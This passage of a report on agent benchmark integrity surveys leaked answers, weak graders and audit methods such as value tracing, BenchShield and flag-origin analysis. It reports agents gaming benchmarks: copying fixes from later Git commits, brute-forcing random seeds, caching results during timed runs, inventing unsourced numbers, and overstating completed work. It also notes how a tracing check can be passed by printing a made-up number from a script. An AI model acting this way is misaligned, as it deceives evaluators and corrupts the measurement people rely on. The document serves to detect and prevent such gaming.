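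Of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, 180 could be converted to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. The new graders agreed with the original ones on 98.7% of the agents' attempts. Houlamy and colleagues then had agents attack the converted tasks, letting them read the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attacks. Separation stops agents from forging results but doesn't fix tests that accept wrong work, and most of the attacks that got through exploited weak tests carried over from the original tasks. None got through because of a flaw in the framework.

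### The agent that did nothing

Some graders can be beaten without any tampering. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is older than BenchJack's and covers honest design mistakes as well as security flaws. It rests on two conditions:

- Task validity: an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
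- Outcome validity: the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded at the task.

A leaked answer breaks task validity, because the agent can produce the right result without the skill being tested. Incomplete tests break outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents passed the tests with incorrect patches on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

One example comes from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks for this by confirming that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

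This also makes higher scores hard to interpret. For every 100 airline tasks, an agent that scored 50% could have earned 38 points by doing nothing and solved only 12 of the 62 tasks that could be completed. A better grader would require evidence that the agent had looked up the booking and told the customer why it could not make the change.

Zhu and colleagues present τ-bench as an example of failed task validity, but the specific checks it fails are on their list for outcome validity. Both classifications are reasonable, depending on how the task is defined. An idle agent can succeed without any skill if the task is to leave the database unchanged, which is a problem of task validity. If the task is to handle the customer correctly, the idle agent has failed and passing it is a grading error, which is a problem of outcome validity.

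Applying the checklist to ten benchmarks revealed problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and incomplete reporting in all ten. KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random tests varied the input's values but never its shape or memory layout.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. One attack works by making a database pause, and the grader looked for the pause command in the database's log without confirming that the command had run. This flaw and another, which let agents directly reach a server that was supposed to be off limits, inflated scores. Fixing both reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

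### Three shortcuts in code that looks ordinary

Reviewers would notice an agent that overwrote its tests but might miss one that exploited a regularity in how the benchmark generates its data or measures speed. Shao and colleagues constructed three of these subtler exploits on MLS-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to test their audit method. Because the cases were constructed, they don't show how often such exploits occur. The same method found no misleading scores in 139 ordinary runs on the Lite version of the benchmark.

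In the first case, a bandit problem, an agent writes a program that repeatedly chooses between several options with unknown payoffs. The program has to use some choices to explore the options and the rest to pick whichever seems best. The benchmark generates the payoffs with a random number generator, which produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same number, called the seed.

Here the seed was an ordinary setting that the program could see or guess. One solution tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the one that matched the first round, then used it to calculate the hidden payoffs. It chose the best option every time and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine strategy. The code opened no private file and read like a very good bandit algorithm. Its only odd feature was setting up a random number generator hundreds of thousands of times, and a reviewer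 would have to know how the benchmark used its seed to see why that mattered. The fix is to use unpredictable seeds that the agent cannot search through.

The causal discovery case is harder to spot because the code has no odd features. The task is to work out from a table of observations which variables cause which others. Finding related variables is fairly easy, but determining the direction of causation is hard because a correlation between A and B usually looks the same whether A causes B or B causes A.

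The benchmark's data generator listed every cause before its effects. A program that considered only earlier columns as possible causes therefore didn't have to work out the direction of any causal link, only which variables were connected. This restriction raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, an inflation of 0.621 by Shao and colleagues' measure. Researchers in this field routinely assume something about the order of the variables, and a reviewer would probably accept the restriction as a modelling choice. It is a shortcut only because of how the generator orders the columns, and shuffling them before the agent receives the data removes the shortcut.

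In the last case, the agent had to write a fast routine for distributing work among the parts of a neural network. The benchmark ran the routine three times without timing it, a common precaution because a program's first runs tend to be slower, and then timed it on the same inputs. The submitted routine saved its results during the warm-up runs and looked them up during the timed ones, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results for reuse is a standard technique and would be good practice in many real systems. The best clue that the routine skipped the calculation is the time, which is far shorter than any real calculation could achieve. The benchmark should use new inputs for the timed runs or clear the program's memory before them.

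AutoLab's task of sorting 50 million numbers has a similar timing weakness because all five timed trials use the same data. As in the hash join task, the agent did the work honestly.

A real run on Terminal-Bench is more ambiguous. The agent had to write a program for Core War, a game in which programs fight each other inside a simulated computer. The grader played 100 rounds against each opponent and let the program keep some memory between rounds. The agent's program tried two strategies, counted the wins and settled on the one that won more. Shao and colleagues consider the score misleading because the program would do worse in a test without that memory. But the grader provided the memory, and learning from earlier rounds is arguably good play. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how precisely the benchmark defined the skill it was meant to measure.

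### Flaws that lower scores

Grading flaws can also make agents score lower than they should. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section broke when the websites they used changed. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lowered the tested agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Shao and colleagues found an AutoLab task in which contradictory configuration files could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

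The designers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 reviewed its tasks by hand, checked them with language models and tested them for exploits before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited all 89 tasks for *Benchmarks as Software*, and the maintainers corrected 28 of them in version 2.1, released in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

Buchanan and colleagues sort the faults into three categories, and some tasks had more than one. In 57% of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the time, memory or other resources were too tight for a correct solution to run reliably. In the task `query-optimize`, the instructions specified one dialect of the database language SQL and the tests required another, according to Terminal-Bench's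 release note. Buchanan and colleagues add that the tests required the database file to remain identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned.

They ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, with the largest gain going to Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. Across all the agents, the relationship was roughly

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

so an agent that had scored 50% would typically score about 54%. The overall ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), but some agents moved by as many as three places. A reader who wants to know which agents are broadly stronger could have relied on the old version. Anyone choosing between two close competitors could not.

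Five tasks account for most of the change. Agents passed each of them at most 15% of the time before the maintainers corrected the tests, and more than half the time afterward. The grader had often rejected valid solutions. Other corrections made tasks stricter by removing credit for wrong answers, and the two weakest agents' scores fell. These agents gained little from the repairs because 19 of the 28 tasks were hard and they seldom solved them anyway.

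The audit used AI agents to flag suspicious tasks, but people made the final decisions. The automated process caught 20 of the 28 tasks on the eventual list of corrections (71.4% recall) and flagged another 15 that the maintainers left alone (57.1% precision). These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, since its reports had helped to produce the list. To catch tasks broken by outside changes, Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler check, rerunning the reference solution to see whether it still passed.

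Time limits had a large effect even after the corrections. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 timed out. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. Allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap, which suggests that Codex had mainly made the model faster. A time limit is reasonable if the benchmark is partly meant to measure speed, but a low score under one does not show that the agent could not do the task.

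## Checking the source of tasks and answers before any run

Some of the leaks described above were in place before any agent started work. The later commits in SWE-Bench Pro's containers, for instance, were there for anyone who looked. A provenance requirement obliges a benchmark's designers to look, by answering five questions about each task before they publish scores:

- Where did the task come from?
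- When did the task and its answer become public?
- Who wrote the reference answer?
- Where do copies of that answer exist?
- Can the agent reach one of them during a run?

The fix for a typical SWE-bench task was already public when the designers built the task, and copies exist well beyond the project's own repository. After Poolside tried blocking GitHub, agents looked for reference solutions in web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Nobody can list every copy of a public fix, so most practical controls deal with the last question.

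The answers can also differ within a single benchmark. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can build an agent for a business. The model interviews a simulated customer, explores the company's data and writes the agent, which the benchmark scores on held-out cases. The seven tasks have 367 such cases in total.

| Task | Cases | Origin of the cases |
|---|---|---|
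| Slides | 10 | Five simulated requests, five built from public documents |
| Invoice review | 60 | A store of invoices that the model sees only in part |
| Customer calls | 50 | Transcripts written by a language model and spot-checked by a person |
| Customer records | 50 | 30 questions from the public benchmark CRMArena, 20 new ones |
| Contract compliance | 50 | Contracts from a public dataset, paired with one of four company policies |
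| Airline service | 50 | A successor to τ-bench |
| Banking service | 97 | A successor to τ-bench |

Srivastava and colleagues describe the first five tasks as new, but the customer records task takes most of its questions from CRMArena. Of the 367 individual cases, 177 (48%) come from published benchmarks. A provenance record that listed sources only by task would not show this reuse.

### Removing the later history

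Poolside noticed leaked history while training its coding model Laguna M.1, when the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over one weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The agent had been finding the fixes in later commits. Poolside then found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and a smaller one in SWE-bench Multilingual. The designers of that benchmark had removed the other branches but left the tags, which are labels that mark particular versions of a project. A tag on a later version can lead an agent to the fixed code.

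SWE-PolyBench's published container images were clean, but anyone who built fresh images from its code would bring the leak back. A provenance record therefore has to identify the exact image an evaluator used, not just the benchmark.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) evaluates the company's two models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. It reports that agents could game all four to some degree, through either leaked history or web searches. Poolside removed the later tags from the Multilingual images and every commit after the starting point from the Pro images. It ran all its reported evaluations on the patched images and sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers.

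This makes Laguna's own scores more trustworthy but complicates the comparison with other models. Most of the other scores in the report come from the developers' own announcements, and those developers may have used images that still contained the fixes. Jain found that models can lose many points when evaluators close such leaks, so the comparison may be unfair to Laguna. Other changes could favor Laguna. For example, Poolside allowed three hours for every Terminal-Bench task, and longer limits tend to raise scores on that benchmark.

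Deleting a Git branch doesn't immediately delete its commits, because Git keeps the data for a while, along with a log of where each branch used to point. The software company Superconductor describes a fuller cleanup that keeps the task's branch and the history before the starting commit, removes all other references, clears the logs, and then deletes every commit that nothing points to.

### Keeping answers out of the agent's container

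Designers also add material such as reference answers and scoring files, and the agent's tools should not be able to reach any of it. In AppSci-Bench, the environment contains only part of the company's data while the model is building its agent, and on most tasks that part includes no record used in the evaluation. When the model finishes, the benchmark shuts down the model's container before starting the evaluation environment. The two environments have the same network address, so a background process that the model had left running could otherwise connect to the new one.

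The model needs a description of its task, but the full description file also covers the evaluation data and the reference solution. Srivastava and colleagues create the model's copy from a list of permitted fields, so any field they forget to list is left out, whereas a list of forbidden fields would let it through. A program then scans the copy for leftover evaluation material and stops the run if it finds any. The model could also have learned from one log's file name that its customer was a simulator, so its container gets only its own log files instead of the whole folder.

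The customer records task is an exception because it uses the same database for building and evaluation and holds back only the questions. Srivastava and colleagues consider this safe because each answer must be computed from ordinary records rather than read from a stored label. But the database is an exact copy of the one in CRMArena's public repository, and 30 of the 50 questions are also public. A model that recognised the database might remember the questions, and separating the containers would not prevent this.

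### Four gates before a scored run

Every AppSci-Bench task has to pass four checks, or release gates, before anyone, model or human, attempts it for a score:

1. **R1 looks for leaks.** A program searches everything the model could see in a trial run: a snapshot of its files, the record of its model calls and the event log. It looks for three kinds of marker, which indicate privileged files, pointers to the evaluation data and leaked context. A person then reads each match in context and decides whether it is a real leak.
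2. **R2 requires repairs.** The designers must close every leak that R1 has confirmed.
3. **R3 concerns recognition.** The model must not recognise the benchmark that a task came from. This gate matters most for the 177 borrowed cases.
4. **R4 protects the interview.** AppSci-Bench partly measures whether a model asks its customer the right questions, so no file provided at the start may already contain what the model is supposed to find out by asking.

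Srivastava and colleagues tuned the R1 detector to over-trigger. It produced 348 hits over the seven tasks, about 50 per task, and the human readers found no real leak among them. Some false alarms came from the phrase "ground truth", which the models used for test cases they had made up while building.

Over-triggering is sensible when a false alarm takes a few minutes to read and a missed leak could spoil the benchmark. But it makes the number of hits almost useless for judging how badly a benchmark leaks. All 348 hits here were false alarms, so reporting them as "possible leaks" without reading them would have been wrong, and automatically rejecting every task with a hit could have thrown out sound tasks.

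The 348 hits also do not show how many leaks the detector misses. Measuring that would require planting leaks and counting how many it caught. A text search can find only wording that its designers thought to look for. It would miss an answer phrased differently, and it would have missed the column order that gave away the causal directions in MLS-Bench, because there was no suspicious text to match. It also cannot search a model's memory, so R3 has to be a separate gate. R3 is harder to settle because a model may recognise a benchmark without mentioning it, and a later model may recognise one that today's models do not.

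### Writing new answers to public problems

Designers can avoid published answers by writing their own. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-BENCH*, did this for a common job in software security. Programs depend on outside libraries, and automatic scanners raise an alert whenever one of those libraries has a known vulnerability, even if the program is in no danger. The agent receives a program's code and the vulnerability's number in a public catalogue, and has to decide whether the program is really affected. If it is not, the agent also gives one of four reasons:

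- The vulnerable code is missing from the program.
- The code is there, but the program never runs it.
- An attack would need a setting that is off by default.
- An attack would need an environment, such as a particular operating system, that the project does not provide.

VEX-Bench takes its cases from pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Shi and colleagues selected requests that named a vulnerability and changed the project's list of libraries. Unlike SWE-bench, VEX-Bench takes only the problem from the pull request and not the answer, because whether a project accepts an update often depends on compatibility or maintenance and doesn't show whether the vulnerability was dangerous.

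Five annotators with experience in software engineering and security worked out the answers, taking about half an hour per case. All five first labelled the same 15 cases independently. Their agreement was 0.667 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After settling their differences, they divided up the remaining cases, and at least one other annotator reviewed each label. Reviewers left 88.3% of the initial labels unchanged. The final benchmark has 75 cases from 35 projects.

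The agent's container has neither the labels nor any Git history, but the agent can search the web. Shi and colleagues therefore checked whether the public pull requests revealed the answers. They read the pull requests for all 75 cases and found only three that discussed whether the vulnerability was exploitable, and none that contained the annotators' label. They also tested whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete the text of 19 pull requests from memory, without tools. The only exact match in 38 attempts was ten tokens long, and it occurred because the pull request repeated its own title, which was in the prompt.

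Reading the requests was more useful than the memory test, which covered only two of the study's nine models and tested recall of text that did not contain the answers. But reading the requests was still an incomplete check, because a project's maintainers could have discussed the same vulnerability elsewhere, such as in a security notice.

An agent can also score 70.7% without knowing anything, by always answering that the program is not affected. The weakest model on this measure, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 71.1%. Shi and colleagues ask for a reason partly to make guessing less effective. An agent that always chose the most common reason would get both the answer and the reason right in only 50.7% of cases.

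Newly written answers carry less authority than existing ones. A SWE-bench reference patch has passed the project's tests and satisfied its maintainers, whereas a VEX-Bench label depends on the judgement of a few annotators. Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 answered that an attack needed a special setting, but the labelled reason was that the program never ran the code. In four of them, the evidence supported both explanations, and a rule about which reason takes precedence determined the label. GPT-5.5 broke that rule in those cases, but its analysis of the program may have been correct.

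### Declaring what an agent may look up

VEX-Bench would hardly work offline, because the agent gets only the vulnerability's number and has to find out what the vulnerability is. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, argue that designers should declare which sources an agent may use and fit the rule to the setting. They write about agents that operate websites and desktop software, and they distinguish three settings:

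| Setting | Main risk | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test sites that the evaluator hosts | The agent finds task instructions, answers or near copies outside the test | Forbid outside retrieval and allow connections only to listed addresses |
| The live web | The agent finds the same material, or the correct answer changes over time | Allow lookup, date the tasks and answers, and log the sources the agent retrieves |
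| A company's internal systems | The company's search index contains the answers, or its developers train on old evaluation logs | Audit the index and any reuse of the logs |

A list of permitted addresses works for closed sites because the evaluator knows in advance which pages the task needs. Nobody knows this for tasks on the live web. The proposed log lets a reviewer discover later that an agent read a leaked answer, but it cannot prevent this. In the company setting, cutting off the internet would not help because the answers would leak from inside.

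Dong and colleagues offer these rules as design advice and have not tested them. In their experiment, they audited 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures, looking for grading errors and broken tasks.

Poolside gives practical reasons to avoid a general network ban. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to download a YouTube video and extract the moves of a game from it. In one run, GPT-5.4 also searched for the moves on speedrun.com, a site about completing games quickly. A ban would stop this shortcut but also make the task impossible. Poolside ran into trouble even when it tried to block only GitHub, because its own setup and grading steps needed the site to install software.

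Some searches are hard to classify without a written rule. On another Terminal-Bench task, an agent found code for a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Poolside declined to call this cheating, since adapting the solution to a related problem is an important engineering skill. A benchmark's designers could reasonably allow or forbid it, but they should decide beforehand and tell the agent. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the task prompt and standard expectations for each benchmark, so that different evaluators get comparable results.

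For SWE-Bench Pro, Poolside added a sentence forbidding agents to use online solutions to the task or copy from the project's other branches, tags or logs. As with Dreadnode's prompts, this reduced cheating but did not end it, at least in early tests on a version of the model that was especially prone to cheating. The sentence was still worth adding because Poolside could then fairly penalise an agent for breaking an explicit rule.

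### What changes after release

Shi and colleagues could say that VEX-Bench's answers were not public when they ran their experiments, but they plan to release the labels with the rest of the benchmark. Agents need web access for the task, so later agents may find the labels online, and later models may see them in training. The provenance check therefore supports the scores from the original experiments much better than a score from a year after the release.

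AppSci-Bench may face a similar problem because its code is now public. Srivastava and colleagues had kept their human participants away from the benchmark's repository to prevent leaks.

Dong and colleagues recommend replacing tasks regularly and varying details such as file names, layouts and data values, so that memorised answers no longer work. They also want designers to give each set of tasks, environments and graders a version number. Without one, readers could not tell whether a score changed because the agent improved or because the tasks changed.

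Keeping the answers private permanently would delay the leak but make mistakes harder to find. Because OpenAI could read SWE-Bench Pro's tasks and tests, it could show that many of the tasks were broken. Dong and colleagues used public trajectories to find that 23 of the 150 recorded failures were wrong. The grader had rejected acceptable work in 16 cases, and the task was broken in the other seven. Outsiders cannot run such an audit on a private benchmark unless its owner gives them access. Otherwise, they have to trust the owner's claim that the answers are correct and have not leaked.

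Even a perfect source check can establish only the conditions of a run, not what the agent did. For the Laguna evaluations, Poolside therefore used an LLM judge to check every run on the patched images, followed by a manual review, and found no significant reward hacking. The judge looked for specific strategies Poolside already knew about, so it could have missed a new one.

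## Tracing where an agent's answer came from

A reviewer can work backwards from an agent's answer, rather than searching the run for known shortcuts, to find out whether the agent calculated the answer, read it somewhere or simply wrote it down. Sediqin and colleagues do this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, using runs that a benchmark has already scored.

Sediqin and colleagues ran their main experiment on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in fields such as medicine and finance. They tested five models in the same harness: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Tracing the answers is one of four checks. The others rerun the grader on the saved output, compare the agent's final report with what it did, and run the agent again. None of the four changes the benchmark's own score. Eleven tasks have graders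 that cannot run offline, so the tracing results cover the other 97. They also applied the checks to public leaderboard runs on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The researchers' employer, Centific, has a commercial interest in the results. *Why AI agent benchmark scores need a trust layer*, by Sediqin, Kovvuri and Dalmia, offers the checks to AI labs, businesses and benchmark designers. Readers can examine the evidence on Centific's public website, *ALE Trust Layer*, which presents results from saved runs of nine agent configurations.

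### Following a value back through the run

The tracing has four steps:

1. **Pick out the answer values.** The software takes single numbers one at a time, so that a made-up number cannot hide among calculated ones. Programs rarely print a large table number by number, so the software accepts a whole table if code that the agent ran produced the file.
2. **Search the run.** It looks for each value in the output of executed commands, in the prompt and files the agent read, and in text the agent typed.
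3. **Label the value.** A value is *derived* if it appears in executed output, *given* if the agent read it, *typed* if its only source is the agent's own text, and *ungrounded* if the search finds no source.
4. **Send unclear cases to a judge.** GPT-5.5 examines the evidence and votes three times. A value counts as fabricated only if a strict majority of the votes say so.

Suppose a task supplies a spreadsheet of clinic visits and a target waiting time of 30 minutes. It asks for the number of visits, the share of patients who waited too long, and a p-value (a measure of statistical evidence) for the difference between two clinics. The agent submits four values, all of which match the reference answer:

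| Submitted value | What the search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Target: 30 minutes | The prompt states it | Given |
| Visits: 412 | The agent's script printed it | Derived |
| Waited too long: 18% | The agent typed it in a note after a script printed 0.1796 | Typed |
| p-value: 0.031 | No earlier appearance, and no statistical test in the run | Ungrounded |

The judge should accept the 18% because it is only a rounded result. It should reject the p-value because the agent never ran a test that could have produced it. The run therefore counts as gamed, even though three of its four values are sound.

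A run can also count as gamed if the agent copies a value it was given when the task required calculating it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks for annotating genetic variants in a clinical task after copying the expected answer from the prompt. The benchmark's designers share the blame, since they put the answer there. By contrast, when Sonnet 4.6 priced a set of stock options, the software traced all 60 of its credited values to the output of code the agent had run or to files it had read.

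The remaining basis for a gamed verdict is the agent's own admission. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 admitted that it could not run the required simulation engine and had built results by hand to resemble the engine's output. Sediqin and colleagues consider an admission combined with a missing source the strongest evidence of gaming. They consider a judge's finding of fabrication the weakest, because it depends on the absence of a trace, but such findings made up 122 of the 136 gamed verdicts across the five models.

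### What the tracing found

| Model | Gamed runs, out of 97 | Runs without a verdict | Gamed runs among recorded passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 (10.3%) | 12 | 1 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (14.4%) | 8 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 (25.8%) | 28 | 3 of 16 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 (39.2%) | 7 | 6 of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (50.5%) | 3 | 10 of 21 |

The percentages include runs that the benchmark scored as failures or gave only partial credit. A task can ask for many values, so an agent can make up one correct value and still fail. Only 23 of the 136 gamed runs were recorded as passes. There were 93 recorded passes in all, so about a quarter of them contained an answer with no traceable work behind it, which is the more relevant figure for anyone reading a leaderboard.

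Gemini's rate is especially uncertain because 28 of its runs have no verdict. In most of these runs, the agent produced no output that matched the form of the reference answer, so there was nothing to trace. The rate is 25.8% if none of the 28 runs was gamed and 54.6% if all of them were.

People checked all 14 gamed verdicts for Sonnet 4.6 and all 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol against the trajectories and confirmed them all. This is good evidence that the method seldom marks a run as gamed when the record contains a source for the answer. It also eases the concern that the judge, GPT-5.5, might have favored GPT-5.6 Sol because they belong to the same family. No one checked the 73 gamed verdicts for the other three models in this way.

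Three newer models had a similar spread, from 6.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 43.3% for Grok 4.7. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the rates were only 4.5% to 12.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 50.5% on Agents' Last Exam to 6.1%, and all four of its gamed runs there failed anyway. The lower rates don't show that Terminal-Bench is harder to game, because many of its tasks ask for code rather than numbers, which leaves few values to trace, and the method does not look for code written only to satisfy the tests. The leaderboard runs also used different harnesses and settings.

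### When a program prints the answer

Hand-checking the runs a method flags as gamed cannot show how many others it missed. To test for misses, Sediqin and colleagues inserted the reference answer into runs that had passed the check. The method caught 36 of 38 cases when the inserted value had no source, but 2 of 45 when executed code wrote the value.

The method counts a value as "derived" if a program produced it, but doesn't confirm that the program calculated it. If an agent puts a made-up number into a script and the script prints it, the number appears in the executed output, just as a real result would. An agent trained to pass this check could learn to do so without doing any more of the work. To catch made-up numbers like this, a reviewer would have to trace the value back through the code to the data it used.

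A gamed verdict means that the run contains no traceable calculation where the task required one. It doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat. The agent may have guessed, remembered the answer or worked it out in its reasoning without running any code. It may also have copied a number from the prompt, mistaking it for part of the instructions. These cases would call for different responses from a developer.

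A clean trace doesn't guarantee honest reporting either. Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest gaming rates but made the most false claims about completing its work, with 55 over the 97 tasks compared with 17 for Opus 5. About half of Sonnet's false claims were mild overstatements, such as saying that every check had passed when its own numbers fell short. As with gaming, a false claim doesn't show that the agent knew it was false.

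### How agents obtained security flags

A capture-the-flag challenge has only one answer, the flag, so a reviewer can look for when it first appears. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this for six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. The models recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

CTF-Abacus puts each run's actions and results in order, then finds the flag's first appearance and its source directly from the trace. An LLM judge identifies the first step, if any, at which the agent actually attacked the target. If the flag came from the target after that step, the solution counts as genuine. If it came from the target without an attack, the challenge probably left the flag exposed. If it came from an outside source or appears only in the agent's reasoning, a person decides how the agent got it.

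| Route to the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that the agent executed | 770 | 72.9% |
| Reasoning that a person verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| Direct exposure, without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recall or outside lookup | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. That share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. It varied far more by benchmark than by model, which suggests that fixing challenges that expose their flags would help more than reducing a model's score by a standard amount.

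Security researchers reviewed 92 runs without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of those without a demonstrated attack. Some disagreement is hard to avoid because the intended attack on a very easy challenge can look just like a shortcut.

The reasoning row raises a problem for the Trust Layer's definition of gaming. People examined 127 flags that appeared only in an agent's reasoning and judged that the agent had worked out 115 of them. A model can decode a short cipher without running a program, but the Trust Layer might count the answer as fabricated because no command produced it. Its gaming rates may therefore include some honest reasoning, even though every verdict people checked held under its definition. This kind of error is less likely for a task such as pricing 60 options, where few people would trust an answer that nobody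 had calculated.

Milner and colleagues' own strict score has the same problem. It counts only executed attacks, which lowers the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6% and changes their ranking considerably (the rank correlation with the original is 0.60). But it also removes credit for the 115 flags that people had accepted as properly worked out. Whether that is fair depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure attacks on a live system or the ability to solve the puzzle.

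Two recorded passes show why the order of events matters. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download a program it needed because the network could not find the host. It searched the local files, found nothing useful, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website, so it read the solution, which contained the flag, in the competition organizers' public repository. Neither agent had attacked anything, and both took a shortcut after a connection failed, so the evaluator may have left them no legitimate way to succeed.

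Milner and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, which searched for suspicious words in the command that first revealed the flag. It hardly worked, raising an alarm for 28.2% of executed attacks and 29.0% of unsupported flags. A command that lists the readable text in a program, for example, can be part of a careful analysis or can simply reveal a flag that somebody left there. A reviewer needs to see the surrounding steps to tell which.

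### A score of zero for a missing source

Tracing is essential when the benchmark gives the agent the answer in advance. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ask agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers. The agent receives the paper and the number to reproduce, such as 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. Any agent could copy that number into its report, so a correct number is evidence of a reproduction only if it came from an experiment the agent ran.

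An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the agent's report as a set of unverified claims and traces every reported number to the execution that produced it. It can also recompute a result from the saved files. It then gives a score from 0 to 10 and records any violations and their severity. Serious violations include copying a number from the paper, hardcoding a constant and substituting another measurement for the one requested. If there is even one serious violation, the scoring program sets the score to zero, whatever score the judge gave.

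Under this scale, an agent that cannot reproduce a result scores higher by being honest. It gets 5 points for rebuilding a missing evaluation, running all of it and openly reporting a different number, 2 for an honest failed start, and 0 for copying the target. The rule stops the judge from being lenient about a serious violation, but the judge still has to find the violation and decide how serious it is.

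Four agents each attempted every paper once. The judge confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts and gave 55 attempts a zero, 53 of them for a serious violation. The agents had claimed 128 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, of which at most 10 were real, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the judge confirmed.

Human graders scored the 396 runs that had started, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge scored an F1 of 0.82 against the human graders on which runs had reproduced the result. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect.) That agreement is respectable, but the judge made enough errors that a zero for a particular run is worth checking.

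The evidence is less secure than the scoring rule. The agent could edit the folder that held its command log and trajectory, and Salunkhe and colleagues had no check that would detect a change. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes how the link between a result and its source was established from how the trace is protected from modification. RECLAIM establishes the link carefully but protects the trace weakly, so a judge could correctly trace a number to a log entry that the agent had invented.

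### Following information during the run

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence outside the agent's control and follows information as it moves. It adapts taint tracking, a software security technique that labels sensitive data and carries the label wherever the data goes.

Before a run, BenchShield maps the task's files, programs and permissions. It then checks whether hidden answers could reach the agent, or whether the agent could influence the grader or the reported score without authorization. During the run, the evaluation software records events such as the agent gaining sight of a file, changing it or handing its work to the grader. LLM judges interpret evidence whose meaning is unclear, but they cannot alter the recorded events. Each run receives one of four verdicts:

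- **Checked:** the evidence satisfies all the checks that apply to the task.
- **VectorExposed:** the task contains a possible shortcut, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation:** the evidence shows that the agent tried or used a forbidden route.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is missing or contradictory, or the system cannot handle the run.

In one task, the agent must work out which telecom billing records belong to the same customer. In one run, it built a program that matched the records. In another, it downloaded the hidden answers from the task's public repository and converted them into the required format. Both runs received full marks. Value tracing might well accept the copied answers, because the agent ran code that produced the final file. BenchShield treats the downloaded answers as forbidden material, even after they are converted.

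Zheng and colleagues tested the runtime checks on 60 tasks, using reference solutions, honest attempts at tasks that had a shortcut, and replays of known exploits. They were able to carry out 144 of the 180 planned runs.

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt, shortcut available | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replay of a known exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

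The reported accuracy of 96% leaves out the 18 inconclusive runs. With those included, BenchShield was correct in 84% of runs. It never gave an exploit the Checked verdict, which would be the most serious error for someone relying on the result. But it wrongly flagged three honest agents as cheating, so a person should review each flag before anyone acts on it.

A detector that saw the agent's trajectory but none of the outside evidence was only 36% accurate. If it judged the same 144 runs, answering "no violation" every time would have been 58% accurate. The result is therefore better evidence about that particular detector than about how much can be learned from a trajectory.

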